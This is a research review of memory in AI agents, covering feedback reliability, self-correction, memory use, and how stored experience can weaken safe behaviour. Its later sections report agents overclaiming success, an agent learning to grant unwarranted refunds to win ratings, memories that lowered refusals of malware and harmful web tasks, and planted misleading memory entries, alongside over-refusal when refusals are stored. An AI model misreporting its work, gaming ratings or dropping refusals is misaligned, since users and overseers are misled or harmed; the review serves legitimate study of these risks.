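An agent's overall gain can come from old knowledge or from adapting quickly to new conditions. Asawa and colleagues separate the two by measuring the gain after a task changes, as in the database migration. They define stability as the gain on the first problem after a change, because the agent has had no feedback on the new conditions and can rely only on what it already knew. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow.

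An expense agent faces the same test when the claim form is redesigned. Remembering which receipts each claim needs gives it an advantage on the first attempt. It is adapting well if it learns the new units from the first rejection and gets the remaining claims right.

The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Full context with the same model and Claude Code showed the most plasticity. ACE and full context with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions. For full context, the cause is unlikely to be a summary that dropped too much, since the earlier problems were normally still in the window. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents keep an early false belief about the database even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

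Outdated memories can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a study in which an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent without memory scored 0.31. This is a negative gain in the terms of Continual Learning Bench. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers, which found that researchers focus much more on accumulating and retrieving records than on correcting or discarding them.

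Some evaluations examine the memory store directly instead of scoring only the agent's answers. Letta's *evaluating memory in production agents* includes a test of what the company calls memory hygiene: whether an agent avoids duplicates and updates outdated entries as it repeatedly edits the same memory. In one task, a single rule is scattered across three places. Strong models such as Claude Opus 5 removed the outdated versions, while weaker ones made minimal edits and left contradictions. This kind of test can locate faults that a score for the final answers would hide, but it can't replace that score because a tidy store may still contain nothing useful. Letta also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells a platform for agents that manage their own memory.

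### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest about whether stored experience helps. All twelve systems in Continual Learning Bench, including ACE, had a positive average gain, and Anthropic's models also did better with memory than without. Asawa and colleagues mainly compared memory systems against a full history, while Anthropic compared memory against no memory or search. Notes can be far better than no memory and still no better than rereading everything, and Mem0's results with GPT-5.4 fit this pattern well.

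The length of the history probably explains much of the rest. Full context did well on sequences of a few dozen problems, where it loses no information and the model has a manageable amount to read. It was not possible with 420 million tokens of documents. An expense agent with 40 past claims may need only its old logs, but one with 40,000 needs some way to select from them.

The quality of the notes seems to depend heavily on the model. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 recorded guesses where Opus 5 recorded tested rules. Most of the models in Continual Learning Bench are older than those in Anthropic's database experiment, so Asawa and colleagues' results for Sonnet 4.6 may understate what notes can do for current models. But newer models would presumably make better use of a full history too, and the decline Zhang and colleagues measured in GPT-5.5 suggests that better models do not automatically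 keep better lessons.

Zhang and colleagues' results also conflict less with Anthropic's than they first appear to. The worst declines came when a model repeatedly rewrote abstract rules from its previous version, without access to the original cases. In the Pokémon experiment, the model corrected a specific fact by checking it against a complete log. The wiki's writers could return to the documents at any time, and the model answered best when it could search both the wiki and the documents. The expense agent would be safer keeping every rejection message, revising its notes occasionally and checking each revision against the messages than rewriting its rules after every claim.

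The missing experiment would run one current model several times on the same long sequence of tasks under each of four conditions: no memory, its full history, searchable logs, and its own notes. Anthropic and Asawa et al. have each run part of this experiment on the same 40 database questions.

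## Do agents use their memories, and can they judge what worked?

Comparing runs with and without memory measures the total effect of experience, but it doesn't show where an agent lost the benefit. For Monday's rejected expense claim to improve Thursday's, the agent has to judge correctly that its first entry failed, credit the failure to the right cause, keep the lesson, retrieve it on Thursday, and enter something different because of it. Let $p_1$ be the chance that the first of these steps succeeds, and let each later $p_i$ be the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. The chance that the lesson improves Thursday's claim is then

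$$P = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5$$

If every step succeeds 90% of the time, $P$ is 59%. At 80% per step, $P$ is 33%. If an agent acts on only half the lessons it retrieves, $P$ can't exceed 50%, however good the agent's judgement and search are.

### Sources of feedback

The first step depends on where the verdict comes from. The table lists the main sources, roughly from most to least reliable.

| Source | Example from the expense agent | What it can miss |
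|---|---|---|
| A program that checks the result | The ledger shows a payment of €118.00 | Rules the agent broke along the way |
| An error message from a tool | The form rejects "42.50" | Mistakes the tool does not check for |
| A second model that reads the full record | A reviewing model compares the claim with the receipt | Errors that both models tend to make |
| A user's rating | The employee gives five stars | Anything the user can't see yet |
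| The agent's own verdict | "Claim filed successfully" | Errors the agent did not notice when it made them |

An agent can reach the correct final result while breaking rules. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) rechecked successful runs for violations of procedure, such as actions the agent had no permission to take. Counting runs with violations as failures lowered GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks from 79% to 58%, and a Mistral model's from 68% to 16%. A language model did the rechecking, and human reviewers confirmed 89.3% of the 150 judgements they checked. An agent that stored the disqualified runs as successes would learn to repeat the violations.

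User ratings are much weaker evidence. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated satisfactory and 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating carried no information about success. A language model that read the tool calls and the customer's goal did better. On a larger set of conversations, the agent had failed in 20.0% of those the model accepted, compared with 40.2% overall. Ratings from models that judged only how the conversation felt did not distinguish successes from failures. Real customers eventually discover that a refund never arrived, so later ratings might be more useful. Training on ratings can also teach a model shortcuts.

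Agents tend to overstate their success when reporting on their own work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents that explicitly announce when they have finished had claimed success in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of having succeeded, and a Gemini model that solved 22% of its tasks put it at 77%. Asking the model to look for bugs tended to improve its estimates, but they were still overconfident. Developers acknowledge the problem in current models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims without verifying them, and notes that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among GPT-5.6's misaligned behaviours.

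A second model may not catch these false reports. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the models used as judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. Simple statistical classifiers found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge, for the same amount of human review.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

*Reflexion* and similar systems raised hopes in 2023 that models could find their own mistakes. Such results can mix two kinds of correction that *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) separates. In one, the model revises its answer using new information, such as a search result or a program's output. In the other, called intrinsic self-correction, it can only reread its own answer. Huang and others reported in 2023 that intrinsic self-correction often failed to improve models' reasoning and sometimes made it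 worse.

A simple calculation shows how review can do harm. Suppose a model answers a share $p$ of questions correctly. When it reviews its answers, it spoils a share $b$ of the correct ones and fixes a share $c$ of the wrong ones. Its new accuracy is

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)c$$

Suppose a model revises its answers, making 10% of the correct ones wrong ($b$) and fixing 20% of the wrong ones ($c$). If its accuracy starts at 50%, it rises to 55%, but if it starts at 80%, it falls to 76%, because the model has more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model.

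Later work has narrowed the original finding without overturning it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Tsui in which models corrected outside errors more readily than their own, and adding the word "Wait" prompted some of the missing corrections. Tsui traced the gap to a shortage of corrections in training data, and other researchers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) treats the decision to revise as a matter of predicting, from signals available beforehand, whether a second look will help. A mistaken judgment can do more harm in a memory store than in a single revised answer, because it can affect every later task that retrieves it.

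### Crediting the right cause

Credit assignment means working out which action or condition produced a result. If the expense form rejects a claim, the cause could be the unit, the date or a missing receipt. If the agent changes all three and the form accepts the next entry, the agent can tell that the correction worked but not which change mattered. MemRL's value updates have the same weakness because they reward every memory in the prompt equally.

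*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) traced stored lessons back to the failed runs that produced them. For Qwen3.5-27B on household tasks, the researchers found four kinds of error, at rates between 32.6% and 46.5%. One kind was dropping an observation's conditions or stating it with more certainty than the evidence allowed, such as turning "this form takes cents" into "forms take cents". Stronger models generally made fewer errors. The agents started with no experience and learned only from failures, which is harder than comparing a failure with a success.

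### Copied examples and repeated errors

A wrong record does more damage if the agent imitates it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more similar a new task was to a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's new output resembled the old one. They call this pattern experience-following. It is useful when the old output was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error, and storing the new run adds another bad example.

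The experiments used agents that query health records, plan a car's path and detect network attacks, mostly running on GPT-4o mini. Each agent started with a small set of examples and followed one of four rules for adding more.

| What the agent added to memory | Health records, correct (%) | Driving, successful (%) | Network attacks, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
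| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing on all three tasks, though the difference on the third was trivial. Saving only what a model approved helped a great deal with health records, but on the driving task the agent still did worse than it had with its original examples. The last row simulates a human reviewer who is never wrong, so it shows the most that filtering could achieve.

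Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, explain why asking another model to regrade the memories may not help. Let $U$ be a memory's true value, $r$ the agent's own grade and $V$ the grade from a second checker. The errors are

$$b = r - U, \qquad \nu = V - U$$

Asadolahi and colleagues prove, within their model of the process, that a checker can correct an agent's inflated grades of its own work only if the checker's errors differ from the agent's. In their experiments, greater capability alone did not provide that independence. Suppose an agent files a hotel bill under the wrong cost centre and grades the run 0.9 when it should be 0. A second model that also finds the cost centre plausible gives 0.9 too, repeating the error. A rejection from the accounts department gives 0 and exposes the mistake.

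Inflated grades also give bad memories more influence when retrieval favours high grades. In the paper's model, inflating a grade by $b$ can multiply that influence by up to $e^{b/T}$, where a smaller $T$ means a stronger preference for high grades. With $b$ at 0.9 and $T$ at 0.5, the limit is about six. On BIRD, a test of writing database queries, an agent with self-graded memory still scored higher than one without memory (54.0% against 52.4%), and one that lowered suspicious grades scored 56.9%.

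Written lessons can also spread errors. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) examined retail tasks in which the agent retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong. Removing the lesson cut the rate of the corresponding error from 50% to 30% and raised success from 40% to 55%, with 60 runs in each condition. The remaining 30% shows that the model often made the same mistake without the lesson.

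How an agent stores its memories affects how long an error lasts. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), the influence of a false entry faded in a system that repeatedly rewrote its memory into one summary, but stayed high in a system that retrieved separate entries. Keeping original records protects an agent from faulty rewriting, but it can also preserve errors, so someone has to mark the records that turn out to be wrong.

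### Recalled facts that don't change the action

An agent with a correct memory may still not use it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of simulated users. For each preference, one test asked about it directly, for example "Do I have any seasonal allergies?", and another gave the system a task in which the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. When users had stated their preferences outright, GPT-4o recalled 99.0% of them but acted on only 37.9% of those it recalled. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on about two thirds. The rate was lowest for health preferences, which are among the most important to get right.

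Feng and colleagues then examined 722 cases where Mem0, running on GPT-4o mini, had recalled a preference but not acted on it, to find which step had failed. Giving the model the original conversation fixed 30.7% of the cases, suggesting that retrieval had failed in those. Stating the preference in a plain sentence then fixed another 53.0%, so in those cases the model had the conversation but missed what it implied. The remaining 16.2% still failed. Most of these apparent failures to use a memory were therefore failures to find or understand it.

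*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) examined agents' actions rather than their advice. The agents handle customer support, IT operations and personal errands over several sessions. In the hardest tasks, a fact changes partway through. For example, a customer agrees to a refund, later renegotiates it, and then asks for payment. With GPT-4.1 mini and embedding search, the latest value was in the prompt in 55 sessions, and the agent acted on it in 30 of those, a failure rate of 45%. With a cruder keyword search, the failure rate was 53%.

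The paper calls this the Ignore Rate, but the name is too strong. The search often returned the old amount along with the new one, and the agent averaged them, asked the user or chose the old one. The measure also depends on finding the exact value in the agent's tool calls. A person who checked 100 sessions found seven in which the agent had used the value in another format, so the true rate is probably lower.

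Stores that overwrite old facts avoided much of the confusion. Across three models, agents with embedding search completed 30% to 95% of the tasks with changed facts, depending on the model and type of work. Agents with a fact store or a regularly rewritten summary completed 70% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 75% of the customer-support tasks with search and all of them with either alternative. The full history also worked well for changed facts, but the most economical design for each type of work produced 2.7 to 3.9 times as much improvement per dollar.

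Agents can act against earlier evidence even when the whole history is in the prompt. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) examined 400 failures by GPT-5.4 mini in simulated physical tasks under this condition. In three of the four task types, most errors were of this kind, such as looking for an object in a place the object had already left.

### Altering an agent's memories

A researcher can test whether a memory causes an action by changing the memory and seeing whether the action changes. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to four systems: ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory, in which several agents share a memory store. The study used nine benchmarks and 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

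Researchers altered full records of earlier runs by emptying them, shuffling their steps or replacing them with records from unrelated tasks. They altered condensed lessons by emptying them, garbling key details or replacing them with unrelated advice or meaningless symbols. A system that relies on the content of its memories should do worse after most of these changes.

Damaging the full records sharply reduced success on most tasks, but damaging the lessons usually made little difference. The full records weren't simply drawing attention away from the lessons, because a similar pattern appeared in ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons. Removing them lowered success on all four types of website tested, but when they were replaced with unrelated advice or meaningless symbols, success barely fell and sometimes rose slightly. Part of the benefit must therefore have come from something other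 than what the lessons said, perhaps just from having a block of text there. Larger Qwen models performed better overall but were no more sensitive to the lessons.

Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why agents may not use their memories. Many lessons are too vague to guide a particular action. The models also give more weight to the current run than to stored advice, according to an analysis of how each part of the prompt affected the output. Finally, some tasks can be done without past experience. On one set of factual questions, the agent scored 62% with intact memories and 63% to 65% with altered ones.

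These results come mainly from success rates, which can miss changes in behaviour, since an agent might take a different route and succeed just as often. Some memories clearly do have effects, such as the wrong lessons in *Beyond Self-Reflection* and the misplaced building in the Pokémon experiment, which made specific claims about the task or its surroundings. A specific memory like "this form takes cents" will probably change what an agent types, but general advice like "check each field carefully" may have no effect.

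### Better labels, repeated evidence and selective reading

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes altk-evolve, a memory system that IBM uses in its agent products. After each run, the agent's model writes one to three lessons. The benchmark's evaluator, not the model's own report, determines whether the run counts as a success or a failure. The system then merges equivalent lessons into guidelines and records how many lessons support each one.

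Those counts let a developer show the agent only guidelines that several runs support. On 168 AppWorld tasks, the benefit depended on the model.

| Guidelines in the prompt | DeepSeek-V3.2, tasks completed (%) | gpt-oss-120b, tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 39.9 |
| Only those with repeated support | 85.7 (47 guidelines) | 53.6 (24 guidelines) |
| A selection for each task | – | 55.4 (about 29 guidelines) |
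| All | 89.3 (191 guidelines) | 51.2 (199 guidelines) |

DeepSeek did best when given everything, including 144 guidelines that each came from a single lesson and would have been discarded if repeated evidence were required. The weaker gpt-oss did best with a short selection. Identical runs varied enough that Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than five tasks, or about three percentage points, as noise, so the difference between 53.6% and 51.2% means little. They also report no run with self-reported labels, so Xiong and colleagues' comparison is better evidence for outside labels.

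A guideline can have repeated support and still be wrong. One popular guideline told the agent to keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the software returned five items at a time, so the agent stopped after the first page. A person rewrote the guideline to set the limit explicitly and continue until a page came back empty. The agent then completed 73.0% of the hardest tasks, up from 66.7%. Jayaram and colleagues say they would not run such a system unattended without some signal of correctness or recency.

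Another remedy is to let the agent decide when to consult its memory. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ExpWeaver, which tells the model that past experience is available and searches the store only when the model requests it. After reinforcement learning on household tasks, a small Qwen model that could choose when to search scored 5.3 points higher than one given memories once at the start, and 8.0 points higher than one given them at every step.

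DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 91.8% of household tasks when it decided when to consult its memory, and 84.3% when the system inserted memories at random steps. When it chose the moment but received an empty result, it completed 86.6%, so both the timing and the content helped. The models tended to consult their memories when they were uncertain about the next step. This is sensible, but it can't prevent confident mistakes. An agent that is sure a form takes euros has no reason to look for a note about cents. GPT-5.2 almost never consulted its memory, which may mean that it didn't need to or that it failed to recognise when it should.

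### Readable notes as explanations

An agent's external notes show what information was available to it, but not whether that information determined an action. This weakens one reason supporters give for using such notes, which is that people can read what an agent has learned. In the faithfulness study, an auditor who read a sensible lesson and then saw the agent succeed could have credited the lesson, although meaningless symbols would have worked about as well.

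Even a complete and correct record may not determine what an agent will do. In one of Mishra and Mishra's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 had the full transcripts of earlier sessions in its prompt. In some sessions it quoted the agreed refund amount but declined to pay it. It noted that the record came only from its own messages repeating what the customer had said, and asked for a supervisor's approval. That is arguably good judgement, but Claude Sonnet 5 completed all of these tasks with the same kind of record, so an auditor could not have predicted the action from the record.

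Deleting a note does not fully test its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that affects later behaviour from one that the agent writes into new lessons based on that behaviour. In the second case, deleting the original note leaves those lessons in the store.

A better test resets the memory store to its state before the action, then runs the task several times with the note, without it and with its content changed. IBM describes an assistant that tried to submit an expense claim before converting the receipt to an accepted format, and had to submit it again. On a later claim, it retrieved a lesson from that run, converted the receipt first and submitted once. The lesson plausibly caused the improvement, but IBM did not run the later claim without it to check.

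## Does ordinary experience weaken safe behaviour?

A lesson that helps an agent finish expense claims may also make it more willing to file one it should refuse. This can happen without an attacker, simply because the agent consults its record of completed work when a doubtful request arrives.

### How memory can favour acting over refusing

Agents learn most easily from tasks they complete, because a payment or a passing test is a clear sign of success. A refusal usually produces neither, even when it was right. Suppose the expense agent handles 1,000 requests correctly, filing 980 claims and refusing 20 that have duplicate receipts. If it stores only completed claims, its memory contains 980 examples of filing and none of refusing. If it stores everything, refusals still make up only 2% of its memory, and three records chosen at random would include at least one refusal

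$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%$$

of the time. Real retrieval isn't random, and a search for "duplicate receipt" should find the earlier refusals. But the agent may not have noticed that the new receipt is a duplicate, and a search for similar hotel bills would mostly return claims that went through.

In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) suggest that the way agents choose what to keep could cause their behaviour to drift. They distinguish the estimated usefulness of a change to an agent's memory, tools or weights from the evidence that the change is safe and authorised. A system that selects changes only for usefulness will keep anything that worked. For example, a manager might approve one claim without a receipt because a restaurant's till had failed. The note "claims without receipts can go through" would be accurate and useful, but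 it would turn a single exception into a general permission. Chen and colleagues do not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict.

Selection for success can reduce refusals even without a memory of past tasks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, used a program called AFlow to find a better arrangement of model calls for ordinary programming problems. The best arrangement had the model write three independent answers and then choose one. They tested it on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests to write malware. The original agent refused 36.3% of them and the improved agent refused 5.6%. If the final step always prefers code to a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three answers are refusals. With independent answers, this would happen

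$$0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$$

of the time, which is close to the measured rate. Nothing in the new arrangement looked dangerous, and the model's weights had not changed.

### Memory and what training instilled

A broader argument is that memory lets a system revise what it learned in training. Developers train a model to refuse fraud and protect private data, and they test those habits before release. But the model's action depends on both its weights $\theta$ and the memory $m_t$ in its prompt, and $m_t$ keeps changing after the tests. An agent could keep its trained concern for privacy but store the conclusion that hotel room numbers are not private. Its values would seem unchanged, yet it would start forwarding room numbers. A more capable agent might conclude that one of its instructions was meant for a different situation, and it would then treat that conclusion as fact in later sessions.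 Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is partly to blame, because it comes late in a model's development and may be shallow enough for later influences to override.

Memory can also reinforce safe behaviour. If the accounts department exposes a fake supplier, a note about it makes an expense agent more careful than it was at release. A stored refusal gives the agent a precedent for refusing again, and a trained model may reject a bad precedent when the stakes are obvious. Whether memory strengthens or weakens safe behaviour depends on what is stored and how the model weighs it. Existing experiments test this only for fairly narrow kinds of behaviour, and none shows an agent reconsidering its basic aims.

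### A coding agent that stopped refusing

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" to mean unintended, harmful change in an agent that improves itself. Their most striking memory result comes from SE-Agent, which fixes software bugs and turns its attempts into strategies for later tasks. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model. It built its memory over three rounds on 50 ordinary programming problems, and the share it solved rose from 46% to 60%. The researchers then put the stored strategies in its prompt and gave it the 160 malware requests.

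| | No memory | With memory | With memory and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused (%) | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Successful harmful requests (%) | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |

The agent refused 159 requests at first and 87 with its memories. Of the 73 it did not refuse the second time, 33 counted as successes for the person asking. In the other 40, the agent neither refused nor fully succeeded, so the drop in refusals is larger than the rise in usable malware.

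Reminding the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide independently restored 20 of the 72 lost refusals. The agent still fixed as many bugs as before.

The prompt without memory described the agent only as a helpful coding assistant. The prompt with memory also included an instruction to use strategies from successful tasks to complete the current one. Shao and colleagues did not test that instruction with an empty or irrelevant memory, so the instruction itself may account for some of the lost refusals.

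Training the weights on harmless material also reduced safety. In one method, a model writes its own programming problems, solves them and trains on the results. The researchers found nothing explicitly harmful in this material, yet every model they tested became less safe. One trained model responded safely to 59.5% of harmful requests. Additional safety training raised this only to 62.75%, still below the model's level before it trained on its own problems. In the examples described in its paper, SEAgent, which operates ordinary computer programs, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training on its own tasks, but did neither afterwards. These results suggest that developers can't avoid drift by replacing notes with weight updates.

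### An agent that bought good ratings

An agent can also learn to please whoever rates it. Shao and colleagues gave seven models invented records of how past users had rated different actions in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The models then handled new requests for which the best-rated action was wrong. In one case, a customer only asked about the exchange policy, and the agent issued a refund, which pleased the customer at the company's expense. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user with a gunshot wound.

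The table shows how many times out of ten each model chose an inappropriate action in one run, as judged by another model. Human judges disagreed with the judging model on at most two of the 40 cases for any model tested.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
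| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

Without the records, no model chose an inappropriate action. The paper reports that with them, leading models, including GPT-5, did so in more than 60% of cases. That fits the average, but GPT-5's rate in this run was 35%. Models sometimes explicitly rejected the precedent. When a user reported a bullet wound in the chest, Claude Sonnet 4 told them to call emergency services. It noted that past users had rated such advice poorly, but reasoned that those users had probably not been in real danger.

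The researchers wrote these records by hand, and the customer-service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The experiment therefore shows that models follow biased records, but not that ordinary work produces such records.

In a second experiment, the records built up as the agent worked. An agent running on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got worse. The logs show that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a reliable way to earn high ratings.

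The change may have been so abrupt because the agent's prompt listed the past success rate of each type of action. If explaining a policy had worked in 30 cases out of 40, and the only refund so far had been rated well, the list would show 75% for explaining and 100% for refunds. One refund could therefore change which action looked best for every later customer. A system that waited for several results before showing a rate would probably change more slowly.

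This was a single run with ten test queries, so each changed answer moves the score by ten percentage points. It shows that a sudden change is possible, but not how often one occurs. The ratings also came from a language model playing the customer. One rating prompt in the paper's appendix tells the customer to give a high score only if a salesperson lies about a drone, so an agent learning from those ratings is rewarded for lying.

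### Harmless tasks on websites and in simulated homes

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether experience can reduce safety even when no ratings are biased. Their agents learned only from harmless tasks, 812 on simulated websites or 269 in simulated homes, and saved what they learned as routines (Agent Workflow Memory) or short strategies (ReasoningBank). The researchers then gave the agents openly harmful requests and measured how many they carried out with and without the stored routines. The requests came from BrowserART (100 requests for agents that use a web browser), Agent-SafetyBench (657 web test cases) and SafeAgentBench (269 dangerous household tasks).

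| Harmful requests carried out, before and after (%) | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Average of all seven models tested | 47.1 → 59.0 | 48.8 → 52.2 | 22.5 → 30.2 |

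The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's percentages make the individual increases look larger than they are. The 35% increase it reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BrowserART is six more requests out of 100. Most of the models also carried out many harmful requests before they had any memories.

With ReasoningBank, which adds memories as the agent works, the rate rose early and then stayed high. In the longest run, an agent based on Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 harmless tasks, and its rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%. The paper describes this as a continued decline in safety, but the difference is about 20 test cases. That gives little reason to expect safety to collapse just because an agent works for longer. Retrieving more memories for each task had a clearer effect. Agents that read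 seven or nine entries carried out more harmful requests than agents that read one or three.

Longer prompts can themselves change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the memories with an equally long expansion of the agent's instructions. On BrowserART, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests with no memory, 51% with ReasoningBank memories and 38% with the longer instructions. Four other models showed the same pattern. Prompt length alone therefore cannot explain why agents carried out more harmful requests when they had memories.

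The researchers attribute the effect to what the memories say, but this control also removed the sentence introducing them as lessons from past work that might help with the task, and that sentence could matter a great deal. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, by largely the same team, found that replacing ReasoningBank's lessons with meaningless symbols often left agents' success rates almost unchanged. To separate the effect of the lessons from that of their introduction, the safety test would need a version that keeps the introduction but replaces the lessons with meaningless text.

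To find the cause, annotators also examined cases in which an agent had responded safely without memories but unsafely with them. In one household task, the agent had to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved sensible advice about activating key components, locating objects and dividing tasks into steps, but nothing about fire, and then planned to follow the request exactly.

In some of these cases, the agent had previously failed only because it could not produce a plan in the right format. It learned the format from its memories and then completed the harmful task. Such cases accounted for 18% to 39% of the changes in the household tests, depending on the model, and for at most 17% on BrowserART. Part of the measured loss of safety therefore reflects the greater competence that memory is supposed to bring, and the agent may have been just as willing to do the harmful task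 before.

These experiments did not test the original argument's claim that memory systems discard refusals, because the harmless tasks gave the agents nothing to refuse. The results show what happens when a memory contains only examples of agents carrying out tasks, which may be common in practice, since most office work is legitimate.

### Storing refusals as well as successes

If a memory full of completed tasks encourages an agent to act, adding examples of refusal might counteract this. Zhao and colleagues tested this idea by mixing 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience. One group stored only runs where the agent had refused the harmful tasks, another stored only runs where it had carried them out, and a third stored both.

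Agents that stored completed harmful tasks became steadily more likely to carry out others. Storing refusals largely prevented this rise, even when the memory also contained completed harmful tasks, which directly supports the view that memory can reinforce good conduct. But agents with stored refusals also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused requests that only looked dangerous. In the household tests, agents that stored a mixture of refusals and completed tasks had intermediate results on both measures.

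After refusing several claims with duplicate receipts, an expense agent might refuse a legitimate claim for two identical train tickets. The agent's record of a refusal would be safer if it included the reason and the evidence, for instance that both receipts had the same serial number.

The size of this trade-off in normal use is hard to predict. If the researchers used the same harmless tasks as before, harmful requests made up about a third of the web agent's experience and a sixth of the household agent's. Most deployed agents would receive far fewer, so their stored refusals might cause less unnecessary caution but also be retrieved less often when needed. The researchers also chose by hand which harmful runs to store. A deployed agent would have to recognise that a refusal was correct, and it could not rely on the usual signs of success to do so.

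### Misleading advice and biased feedback

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) use *MemEvoBench* to examine how agents behave when their memory already contains bad advice. They planted the misleading entries, so the test is close to memory poisoning, but many of the entries resemble honest mistakes. One records that coffee relieved a headache but doesn't mention when caffeine is unsafe. In another type of case, the agent treats a user's one-time consent as permanent.

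The benchmark has 108 cases in which users ask for advice and 83 in which the agent uses tools such as email. Each case has three rounds of related requests, and each of the agent's responses enters its memory. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about careful answers. Averaging the paper's results for nine models over both kinds of case gives these rates of unsafe behaviour:

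| | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without biased feedback | 75.9 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| With biased feedback | 75.4 | 84.9 | 87.8 |

Part of the increase from round to round seems to come from later requests being harder, rather than from drift. On the tool tasks, Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 78.3% to 89.2% even without memory. Comparing the two conditions within the third round avoids this problem, and in that comparison biased feedback raised the rate by eight percentage points.

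The misleading memories themselves had a much larger effect on advice. The table shows three models in the third round, without biased feedback.

| Unsafe advice (%) | No memory | With memory | With memory and safety instructions | With memory, instructions and tools for checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7 | 89.8 | 82.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64.8 | 79.6 | 61.1 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2 | 55.0 | 32.0 | 14.0 |

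The safety instructions told the models to evaluate retrieved content critically. In the last column, the models could also rewrite misleading entries and search the web. Two of the models then gave safer advice than they had with no memory. Web search may explain much of this improvement, because it gave them correct information they otherwise lacked.

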